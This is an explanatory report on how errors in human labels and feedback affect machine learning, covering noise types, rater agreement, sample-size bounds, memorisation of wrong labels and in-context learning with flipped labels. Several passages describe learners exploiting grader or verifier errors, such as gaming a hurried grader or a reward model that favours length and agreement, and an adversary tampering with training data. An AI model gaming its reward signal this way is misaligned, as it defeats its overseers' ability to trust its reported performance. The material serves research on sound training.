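# How errors and imprecision in human feedback affect learning, and whether training beyond human ability needs cleaner feedback

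## Kinds of error in human supervision

Most machine-learning systems learn from human judgments at some stage. People name what a photograph shows, mark an answer right or wrong, or choose between two replies from a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer questions). A label is the answer, category or verdict that a supervisor attaches to an example. Label noise means the errors in a set of labels, whatever their cause.

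Human supervisors make mistakes, and even their correct feedback often contains little information. The kind of error, as well as the number of errors, strongly affects whether a learner can still learn accurately from enough imperfect judgments, and whether training a system to become superhuman needs a cleaner signal than training it to human level. Superhuman here means better at a stated task than the best people, and so better than any unaided human judge of that task.

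### How a model learns from people

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. For each example, it uses its weights, a large set of adjustable values, to compute a probability for every possible label. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the supplied label more probable. The algorithm has no independent way to check the label, so if someone has labelled a tiger "cheetah", training makes the model more likely to label that tiger a cheetah.

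For many tasks nobody can write down the one correct output, but people can still compare two attempts. A rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score, to thousands of such choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe as a standard choice for this purpose:

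P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula allows a person's choices to vary when two responses have close scores, but it assumes the same scores for everyone.

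Reinforcement learning can also work without a reward model. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks a response right or wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. The model writes several responses to one problem, and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. Each response then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts one response out of four, that response has an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each. Training makes the accepted response more likely and the others less likely, even if the accepted response is wrong and one of the others is correct. People still write the answer keys and software tests that the verifier applies.

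### Accuracy and detail

The accuracy of feedback is how often it is right, and its detail is how much information it gives. People often call feedback "precise" without distinguishing the two. A maths teacher who ticks a wrong answer gives inaccurate feedback. If she writes only "wrong" at the end of a flawed ten-step proof, her feedback is accurate but has almost no detail. It rules out the one case in which all ten steps are sound, but leaves 1,023 other combinations of sound and faulty steps open. More detailed feedback is not necessarily more accurate, because a teacher who comments on every step has ten chances to be mistaken.

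### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A grader marking long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the correct answer is 79.637, can make two kinds of error. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a right answer is a false negative.

If a grader checking sums always knows the correct answer but presses the wrong key one time in twenty, the errors are random. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is right or wrong, nothing else about the sum or the response predicts the error. The error rate can still differ between right and wrong responses.

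Suppose instead that the grader has never seen a decimal comma and rejects every answer written as "79,637". This error is systematic because it follows a pattern in the response, and the same grader would repeat it in a thousand more labels.

A hurried grader who reads only the digits before the decimal point makes an error that a learner can exploit. If the correct answer is 79.637, he also accepts 79.2, so the learner can get almost any sum marked correct with a rough estimate. A misprint in the answer key also rewards a wrong answer, but the learner cannot exploit misprints because it cannot predict them on new sums.

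Egashira and colleagues distinguish random from systematic errors in the same way. They note that the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant during training when errors are random, but can change when errors are systematic, because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them. A rate measured before training may then no longer be accurate.

Older work on classification uses other names. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls noise "instance-independent" if it does not depend on the example's features, given the true label. Such noise can be symmetric, with all wrong labels equally likely (with ten digits and a 9% error rate, each wrong digit has a 1% chance), or asymmetric, with some wrong labels more likely than others. Both are random in this report's sense. "Instance-dependent" noise, which does depend on the example's features, is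 systematic.

### Where human errors come from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and split the error that annotator i makes on item j on occasion t into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The first part of the error comes from the item itself. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves any reader unsure who is talking. The second part comes from the person. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The third part comes from the person's state at the time, as when a tired or distracted annotator marks a statement about Venus as false after previously marking it as true. Asking the same person again helps only with the third part. Asking other people helps with the second to the extent that their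 biases differ, but the first remains however many people answer.

Chew and colleagues fitted this model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. That figure is partly circular, because labels counted as wrong when they differed from the consensus, and ambiguity was measured from the same labels.

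Raters also have limited time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, professionals needed over an hour on average for each comparison of work products. A rater with five minutes has to rely on surface features, which mislead in known directions. Common faults of preference data, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), include longer answers looking more helpful and raters preferring fluent wrong answers. Lack of knowledge has similar effects. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop abstract, reports that reward models often give more weight to length or to agreement with the user than to factual correctness, and that a major reason is that annotators cannot always judge what they read. Such biases are obvious candidates for exploitable error, because a language model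 can always write more or agree more.

Unclear instructions cause errors that are harder to detect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently, so re-testing them would not reveal the disagreement. Other raters have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Their answers can be inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this inconsistency is systematic rather than random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

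Finally, a question may have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A label that allows only one year will count some well-informed people as wrong.

### How often labels are wrong

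The best-known count of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). It covers the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Test sets are the examples that researchers hold back to measure a trained model. An algorithm compared a model's predictions with the given labels and flagged suspicious cases. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example or, for the largest sets, each example in a random sample of those flagged. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed that the given label applied.

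On average, 51% of the flagged cases turned out to be errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches, and was 5.83% for the photographs of ImageNet. The workers checked only the examples that the algorithm flagged, so these estimates leave out any errors it missed and could be too low. Some of the workers' "corrections" were also wrong, even when all five workers agreed.

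Northcutt and colleagues describe most of the errors as systematic mislabelling, but they use "systematic" more broadly than the definition above. The detection method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, as when annotators mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players. Under that definition, these errors are random if every tiger photograph is equally likely to be mislabelled, and systematic if, say, distant tigers are more likely to be mislabelled than near ones.

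### Agreement, disagreement and error

Language model responses seldom have a correct answer to check against, so researchers report how often raters agree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports after a filter had removed the visibly poor ones. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of ordinary responses. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) had two native Persian speakers judge whether a model's output on a Persian idiom was correct, incorrect or invented, a question with a firmer answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people agree with their own earlier judgments by having ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, 75 comparisons in all.

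| Work | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work products | 71% |
| Lv and colleagues | Pairs of research reports, both good | 71.4% |
| *TaP* | Pairs of model responses | nearly 80% |
| *FFE-Hallu* | Correct, incorrect or invented | 83.5–94% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same pairs, the same person, three days later | 68% |

In the last study, people chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

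Raw percentages overstate agreement between raters, since two people who toss coins over a pair of responses agree half the time. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Lv and colleagues' 71.4% becomes (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.43. Published kappas also depend on how the data were filtered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most, but this was after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. Zhang and colleagues kept the disagreements in and found 0.27 and 0.39 on two comparable datasets, using the same kind of measure. The 0.89 therefore describes the filtered data and is weak evidence of how much raters agree.

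Agreement between raters can be converted into an error rate by assuming that one response in each pair is truly better and that raters err independently with probability p, but both assumptions are doubtful. Under them, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². Agreement of 71.4% would then imply that each rater is wrong about 17% of the time.

Often neither response is truly better. Zhang and colleagues found that raters clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have several. Preferences about length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, underspecified requests in 20% and 22%, and faults that some raters may have missed or forgiven in 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately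 on the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

Chua and colleagues asked Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses separately. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses each won majority acceptance, which shows that forced choices hide acceptable alternatives. The result is weaker evidence for their claim that distinct cultural viewpoints explain the pattern, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent acceptance at that rate would alone produce the same result on about 80% of prompts.

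Letting people review their own work is a better way to separate error from difference of view. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators explain each label and later judge the explanations again, and it counts a label as an error when the person who gave it rejects it. Chew and colleagues applied this test to the same sentence pairs as before and found the opposite pattern, with items hardly differing (a standard deviation of 0.05) and annotators differing a great deal (1.19). Annotators had departed from the consensus mostly on ambiguous items, but they were, if anything, less likely to reject those labels later. The numbers are rough because there were only four annotators, but a majority vote would have recorded many of these considered judgments as noise.

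The assumption that raters make errors independently also fails, and this hides real errors rather than creating false ones. If every rater mistakes length for quality, they will agree on the wrong response. In *TaP*, language models acting as raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human raters. The models may have had better judgment or merely shared the same habits, and it is impossible to tell which from the agreement rate.

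## Why large datasets can absorb random label errors

If 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, about 70 will be right. As long as their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 such polls.

Most training sets have only one label for each example, so a learner cannot take a majority vote on each one, but it can combine labels across examples that follow the same rule. A model that sorts handwritten digits cannot determine whether a particular image of a 7 has the wrong label. But if most images with a flat top and a slanted stroke are labeled "7", a rule that links those strokes to "7" will fit the labels better than other rules.

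### The inverse-square law

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many labels this kind of pooling needs. In their model, each example's correct yes-or-no label flips with probability η, independently of everything else. The rate η has to be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information.

The learner has a list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and chance has flipped the label. For a rule that is wrong on a share d of examples, the expected rate of disagreement is therefore

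d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

When a fraction η of the labels, less than half, is flipped at random, each rule can still be scored by the share of labels it disagrees with. The flips add η to every score and multiply the differences between scores by 1 − 2η, but they leave the rules' order unchanged. On clean labels, a perfect rule scores 0% and a rule that is wrong a fifth of the time scores 20%. With 30% of labels flipped, they score 30% and 38%, and with 45% flipped, they score 45% and 47%.

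A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. Chance fluctuations in a measured rate shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the resulting bound as

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here m is the number of examples, N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate that the chosen rule must stay below, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse rule. If η is unknown, the learner can use any upper limit on it that is below one half.

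Angluin and Laird's illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches. Some searches missed hidden goods, and others caught innocent travellers whose bags someone else had used. The official wants a rule that is right at least 80% of the time, and wants to be 98% sure of finding one. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, the bound works out as follows:

| Labels flipped (η) | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples that suffice |
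|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 576 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 3,598 |
| 45% | 100 | 57,565 |

Moderate noise adds relatively few examples to the number needed, but that number rises steeply as noise approaches one half. The number of candidate rules matters much less. Going from a thousand rules to a million would raise the figures in the last column by only 60%. Neural networks do not choose from a finite list of rules, but Diochnos notes that a measure of the complexity of the possible rules can replace ln N, while the noise factor stays the same.

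The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but the learner may need fewer. Laird had already found a tighter bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The noise factor, however, seems unavoidable. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same (1 − 2η)² factor for learners that run on quantum computers. This lower bound also applies to ordinary learners, because a quantum learner can do anything an ordinary learner can.

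The law describes how much information the labels contain, but extracting that information is a separate problem. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of rule, so no known method is fast in every case. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary neural network training finds a good rule from noisy labels.

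### Diluting clean labels with random ones

In earlier experiments, researchers had usually added noise by replacing right labels with wrong ones, which also reduced the number of right labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues separated these effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images and adding α randomly labelled images for each one. A random label could be any class, including the right one. With ten digits and α = 100, about 11 of every 101 labels are right (the clean one and about ten that are right by chance). Each wrong digit also gets about ten, so the right digit leads by only about one label in 101.

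Even so, a four-layer convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled MNIST test digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network exceeded 85% with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network reached 70% with five random labels for each clean one, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. Larger networks generally performed better. A perceptron, the simplest network in the comparison, reached only 40% on MNIST at α = 100.

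Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images with different labels. This could have made the task easier, because a network cannot memorise a single answer for an image that comes with a hundred conflicting labels. To check, they trained on 2,500 clean digits and put the noisy labels on other images, and the results were essentially the same. Randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, lowered accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled images from the task itself, and images of pure static did not lower it noticeably.

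Networks can tolerate random label errors partly because training averages over many examples. The algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. The changes from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point in a consistent direction. The remaining signal is weak, much as it would be in a smaller batch of clean examples, so Rolnick and colleagues describe noise as reducing the "effective batch size". When they varied the batch size from 32 to 256, larger batches made training more robust to noise. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, and accuracy then did not fall as noise increased.

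The networks still needed a minimum number of clean labels, and this minimum rose with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of examples needed therefore rose 23-fold, from about 22,000 to about 510,000.

The inverse-square law predicts nearly the same figure. When one label in every 1 + α is clean and the rest are random, the clean share, 1/(1 + α), replaces 1 − 2η in the law, and the two are equal when there are two classes. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 reduces this share from 1/11 to 1/51, so the law predicts that about (51/11)² ≈ 21 times as many examples are needed. This comparison uses only two thresholds from one dataset, so it shows that the experiment is consistent with the law but is not a careful test of it.

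Clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones, and someone with only a few hundred examples does not have enough data to compensate for noise. Rolnick and colleagues also limited their claims to non-adversarial noise, which matters for any conclusion about AI safety.

### The true label must stay the most frequent

Real annotators favour some wrong answers over others. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, making some wrong digits more likely than others, such as those a network most often confused with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the true label was even slightly more common than any false one. It fell when one false label became about as common as the true one. At an exact tie, collecting more labels does not help, because they give no reason to prefer the true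 answer.

Past that point, a model learns the wrong answers. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced every MNIST training label with a random wrong digit. Their network scored 0.5% on test images, compared with 10% for blind guessing, because it had learned to recognise the digits well enough to avoid the right answer.

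A low average error rate does not guarantee that the true label is the most common one on every kind of example. Angluin and Laird show this with two items whose true answer is "yes". Item a makes up 10% of the examples, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Item b makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. Fewer than half of all labels (49.2%) are wrong, and the correct rule, "yes" to both, disagrees with exactly those. But the rule "no to a, yes to b" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so a learner that minimises disagreement will choose it, and more data will make that choice more certain. Similarly, when most annotators share a false belief, the true label is outnumbered on the questions that the belief affects, however accurate the annotators are elsewhere.

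However, errors do not have to be fully random for a large dataset to absorb them. Diochnos describes "Massart noise", in which the error rate varies from one example to another but stays below a limit of less than one half. This model suits human experts who find some cases harder than others. Such errors are systematic because they depend on the example, but the true answer is still the majority label for every example. With enough labels, no rule can therefore fit them better than the true one. The examples with the highest error rate determine how many labels are needed in the worst case, because the true label has the smallest lead on them.

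An adversary who can choose the examples as well as their labels can do far more damage with far fewer errors. Suppose that two candidate rules differ only on a rare type of case that makes up 5% of the data, and that the learner must get its error rate below 5%. If the adversary adds wrongly labelled copies of the rare case until its right and wrong labels are equally frequent, no learner can tell which rule is correct. This takes five bad examples for every 100 good ones, or about 4.8% of the total. Kearns and Li proved in general, as Diochnos sets out, that no learner can be sure of getting its error rate below ε when the rate of such tampering is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Random flips at the same 4.8% rate would raise the number of examples needed by only about a fifth.

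### Memorising wrong labels

Large networks can fit individual examples as well as patterns that many examples share. The argument so far has assumed that they can fit only shared patterns. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can fit a training set with entirely random labels, which have no rule to learn. Arpit and colleagues later found that networks first learn simple patterns from the right labels and only afterwards fit the wrong ones, according to *ChronoSelect* (2025), which proposes a method for training on noisy labels.

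Baygorrea and Gomes measured both stages. They gave a random share of the 60,000 MNIST training images wrong labels, then trained a network with about 670,000 weights on the whole set for 200 passes.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Passes to reach it | Accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
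| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the network gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images after five passes through the data. By about the twentieth pass it reproduced half of the wrong labels, and by the end of training it reproduced 98% of them. Its accuracy on new images fell towards the share of correct labels in the training data, as if it were copying the label of the most similar training image.

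An example changes a network's weights more when the network's answer is further from the label. Once the network gives the true digit a probability of 99%, the error is only 0.01 on a correctly labelled image but 0.99 on a mislabelled one, so the mislabelled image has far more influence. On the first pass through the data, wrong labels push the weights in different directions and their effects mostly cancel. On later passes, each mislabelled image returns with the same wrong label, which the network can gradually fit using details found only in that image. Training on one mislabelled image 200 times repeats the same error, whereas any errors in 200 new examples would be independent of each other.

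Networks do not always fit the right labels before the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first when every training step used the whole dataset as one batch. The same order appeared in a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Networks can therefore fit label errors even early in training, and how the algorithm divides the data into batches seems to affect this.

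A model can memorise errors without losing much accuracy on new problems. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned reasoning tasks from data that included false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They learned the general method first and then memorised the false answers, but still solved new problems almost perfectly. The MNIST network, by contrast, lost accuracy on new images as it memorised errors. The experiments differ in task and model, so it is unclear which difference matters. Exact arithmetic may make it easier to store an exception without changing the rule.

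One remedy is to stop training early, but it is hard to know when. Baygorrea and Gomes tried two simple rules: training to the end, and stopping when the error on the training labels levelled off. Test accuracy was between 12 and 66 percentage points lower with these rules than at the best stopping point. Another approach is to use the early stage of training to find mislabelled examples. *ChronoSelect* describes the common assumption that examples the network consistently fits well probably have correct labels. However, an unusual example with a correct label can also be hard to fit, so a filter may remove it along with the errors.

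### Correcting for a known error rate

If the error rate is known, simple arithmetic can undo its average effect. Rearranging the formula for disagreement gives

d = (disagreement − η) / (1 − 2η)

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a rule that disagrees with 34% of all the labels has a true error rate of (0.34 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 10%.

Noise-correcting losses apply the same idea during training. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. If ℓ(y) is the penalty for the label that the learner received and ℓ(y′) the penalty for the opposite label, the corrected penalty is

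[(1 − η) ℓ(y) − η ℓ(y′)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the penalty that the true label would have given.

Correction is most useful when the two kinds of error have different rates. Suppose annotators miss 40% of true "yes" cases but wrongly mark only 5% of "no" cases as "yes". Among examples that have a 60% chance of being a true "yes", only 38% will be labeled "yes" (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05), so an uncorrected model will predict "no". Subtracting 0.05 from 0.38 and dividing by 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 brings the estimate back to 60%.

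The method assumes that the error rates are correct and depend only on the true class. If annotators mostly miss faint or unusual cases, a single average rate will correct the clear cases too much and the faint or unusual ones too little. Correction also does not reduce the number of examples needed. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies chance fluctuations. When the error rate η is 45%, they grow tenfold, and it takes 100 times as many examples to bring them back down.

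Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can estimate the error rate, η, from the noisy labels. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the smallest disagreement among the candidate rules is a good estimate of η. Their procedure tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as upper limits until one is safely above that smallest disagreement. It works only if the correct rule is among the candidates and there are enough examples that no wrong rule fits well by luck. It fails when the learner memorises the labels. With 40% of labels wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes's network ended up agreeing with 98.7% of its training labels, which would suggest an error rate of about 1%.

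### Random noise in language-model data

In pre-training, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large collections of text. Text from the web includes gibberish from decoding errors and abandoned sites. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this gibberish does. They added random tokens to OpenWebText, a collection of 8 billion tokens, and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on the mixtures.

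Prediction loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the training data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%. Part of this small increase came from the models training on less real text in the same number of steps, because the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained on equal amounts of clean data.

They then used the models' internal features to classify text in four standard tests. With a simple classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one with 20% noise. With 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, the average fell to 69.8%, even though this noise raised the prediction loss less than uniform noise did. That difference disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so the evidence of lasting damage is weak.

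Ru and colleagues argue that gibberish does little harm because it does not overlap with real text. The preceding tokens distinguish the two, so what a model learns from gibberish hardly changes its predictions for real sentences. Images of static in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment similarly did no noticeable harm. A fluent false statement is different, because learning it lowers the probability a model gives to the true statement in the same context. Ru and colleagues did not measure the effect of that kind of error, and their models were far smaller than current ones. Their experiment supports leaving some random gibberish in a very large dataset, but it offers little evidence about wrong answers or mistaken human judgments.

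## Small numbers of examples and the choice between more labels and better labels

Averaging away random errors takes many labels. Suppose someone labels photographs of ten species of mushroom and gets one label in ten wrong at random. With a million photographs, about 100,000 per species, about 90,000 photographs of each species are labeled correctly. But with only ten photographs, one per species, a single mistake teaches the learner a wrong name, and there are no correct labels for that species to outweigh it.

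The share of wrong labels also varies more in small sets. In a million labels with a 10% error rate, the share will almost always lie between 9.9% and 10.1%. A set of ten labels with the same error rate has no errors about 35% of the time and three or more about 7% of the time, so the average rate is of little use for predicting the number of errors in a particular set of ten.

However, a language model pretrained on millions of film reviews can already tell praise from complaint. Ten labelled reviews may only show it which of its many skills to use, and that takes far less information than teaching it the skill.

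Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how a strong starting belief can protect a model from errors. Suppose a model considers two readings of its examples: either the labels have their ordinary meanings, or someone has swapped "positive" and "negative". It starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the ordinary reading and expects 10% of labels to be wrong under either reading. Each label that fits the ordinary reading multiplies the odds by nine (0.9/0.1), and each label that fits the swap divides them by nine. After ten labels with one error, the odds favour the ordinary reading more than they did at the start. After four swapped labels and no correct ones, the odds are about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the swap. A learner like this would ignore occasional errors but quickly adopt consistent ones, though real models behave this way only in part.

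### Wrong labels in prompts

In-context learning means that a language model uses examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A typical prompt contains 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) randomly replaced the labels in prompts containing labelled examples. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. When every label was wrong, one model still kept 92% of the benefit of the examples on classification, though another model's performance fell by nearly 10%.

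Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues swapped the example texts for unrelated sentences, performance mostly dropped by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points, at least for models that predicted the label directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify what sort of text to expect and which answers were possible, and the rest came from their earlier training.

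Consistently reversed labels favour an alternative rule, unlike random labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a Google team reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned the reversed rule. GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, fell only to about chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found larger models easier to sway, across several datasets and model families.

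Training in following instructions had an influence as well as size. With all labels reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions with extra instruction training never fell below chance. That training improved their ability to learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it also made them rely more on the ordinary meanings of words.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models followed reversed labels well above chance, but their predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, even in the longest prompts. A Bayesian learner would have kept moving towards the reversed labels as it saw more examples.

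### What newer models do with wrong examples

Some small models follow reversed labels too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found this on some tasks even in models with little more than a billion weights. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned reversed sentiment labels but needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

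In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight reversed ones, so the reversed examples moved it about halfway to full reversal. The paper argues that models of up to 12 billion weights cannot reverse their labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model.

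The harm an error does depends heavily on whether the model could do the task without the examples in its prompt. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that performance fell little with up to 40% of the examples wrong, although errors near the end of the prompt did more damage. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks that models could not do without examples. In one, the model had to work out from solved problems which arithmetic operation, such as addition or multiplication, a symbol stood for.

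A single wrong example in a prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. The damage persisted when the prompt also included seven correct examples. When the wrong example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the model had followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time. A majority vote among the examples would have found the right rule every time, so we can't assume that a model will pool the examples in a prompt in the way that protects training on large datasets from errors.

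Flawed examples can do more harm in longer prompts. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples with either a wrong final answer or wrong steps that ended in the right answer. Four or five such examples made little difference, but with 40, accuracy on school mathematics and on questions about dates fell by about half. When the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", examples with wrong answers led the models to reverse their own answers, while examples with wrong steps did little harm.

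Examples with too little variety can also mislead a model. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items from the other class. None got more than 12% right. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were the same, and 0% when all eight were. Both Liu and Jiao and colleagues tested models of at most 8 billion weights, so these failures may be milder in the largest current systems. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length made better use of ready-made worked examples than other models of similar size. The paper suggests, but does not establish, that the reasoning helps them interpret examples that do not suit them well.

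The sensitivity of larger models can also help them. A model that handles images and text often says that a three-legged peacock in a picture has two legs, because peacocks usually do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 correctly labelled pictures in the prompt, including other animals with unusual numbers of legs. Across this and four similar tasks, accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 27.2 points for a model with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 for one with 32 billion, while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less. Larger models seem to learn more from the labels in a prompt, so correct labels help them more and consistently wrong ones do more harm.

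### Small, carefully chosen training sets

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for small fine-tuning sets in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, most of them selected from online forums and how-to guides. In 43% of comparisons, human judges rated its responses as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model.

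In a side experiment in *LIMA* with a smaller model, filtering the forum answers for quality raised a helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many answers did not raise it. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. But their filter selected answers by readers' votes, length and style, without checking facts. *LIMA* is therefore good evidence that a strong model needs few examples to learn how to respond, but only weak evidence about how many factual errors those examples could contain.

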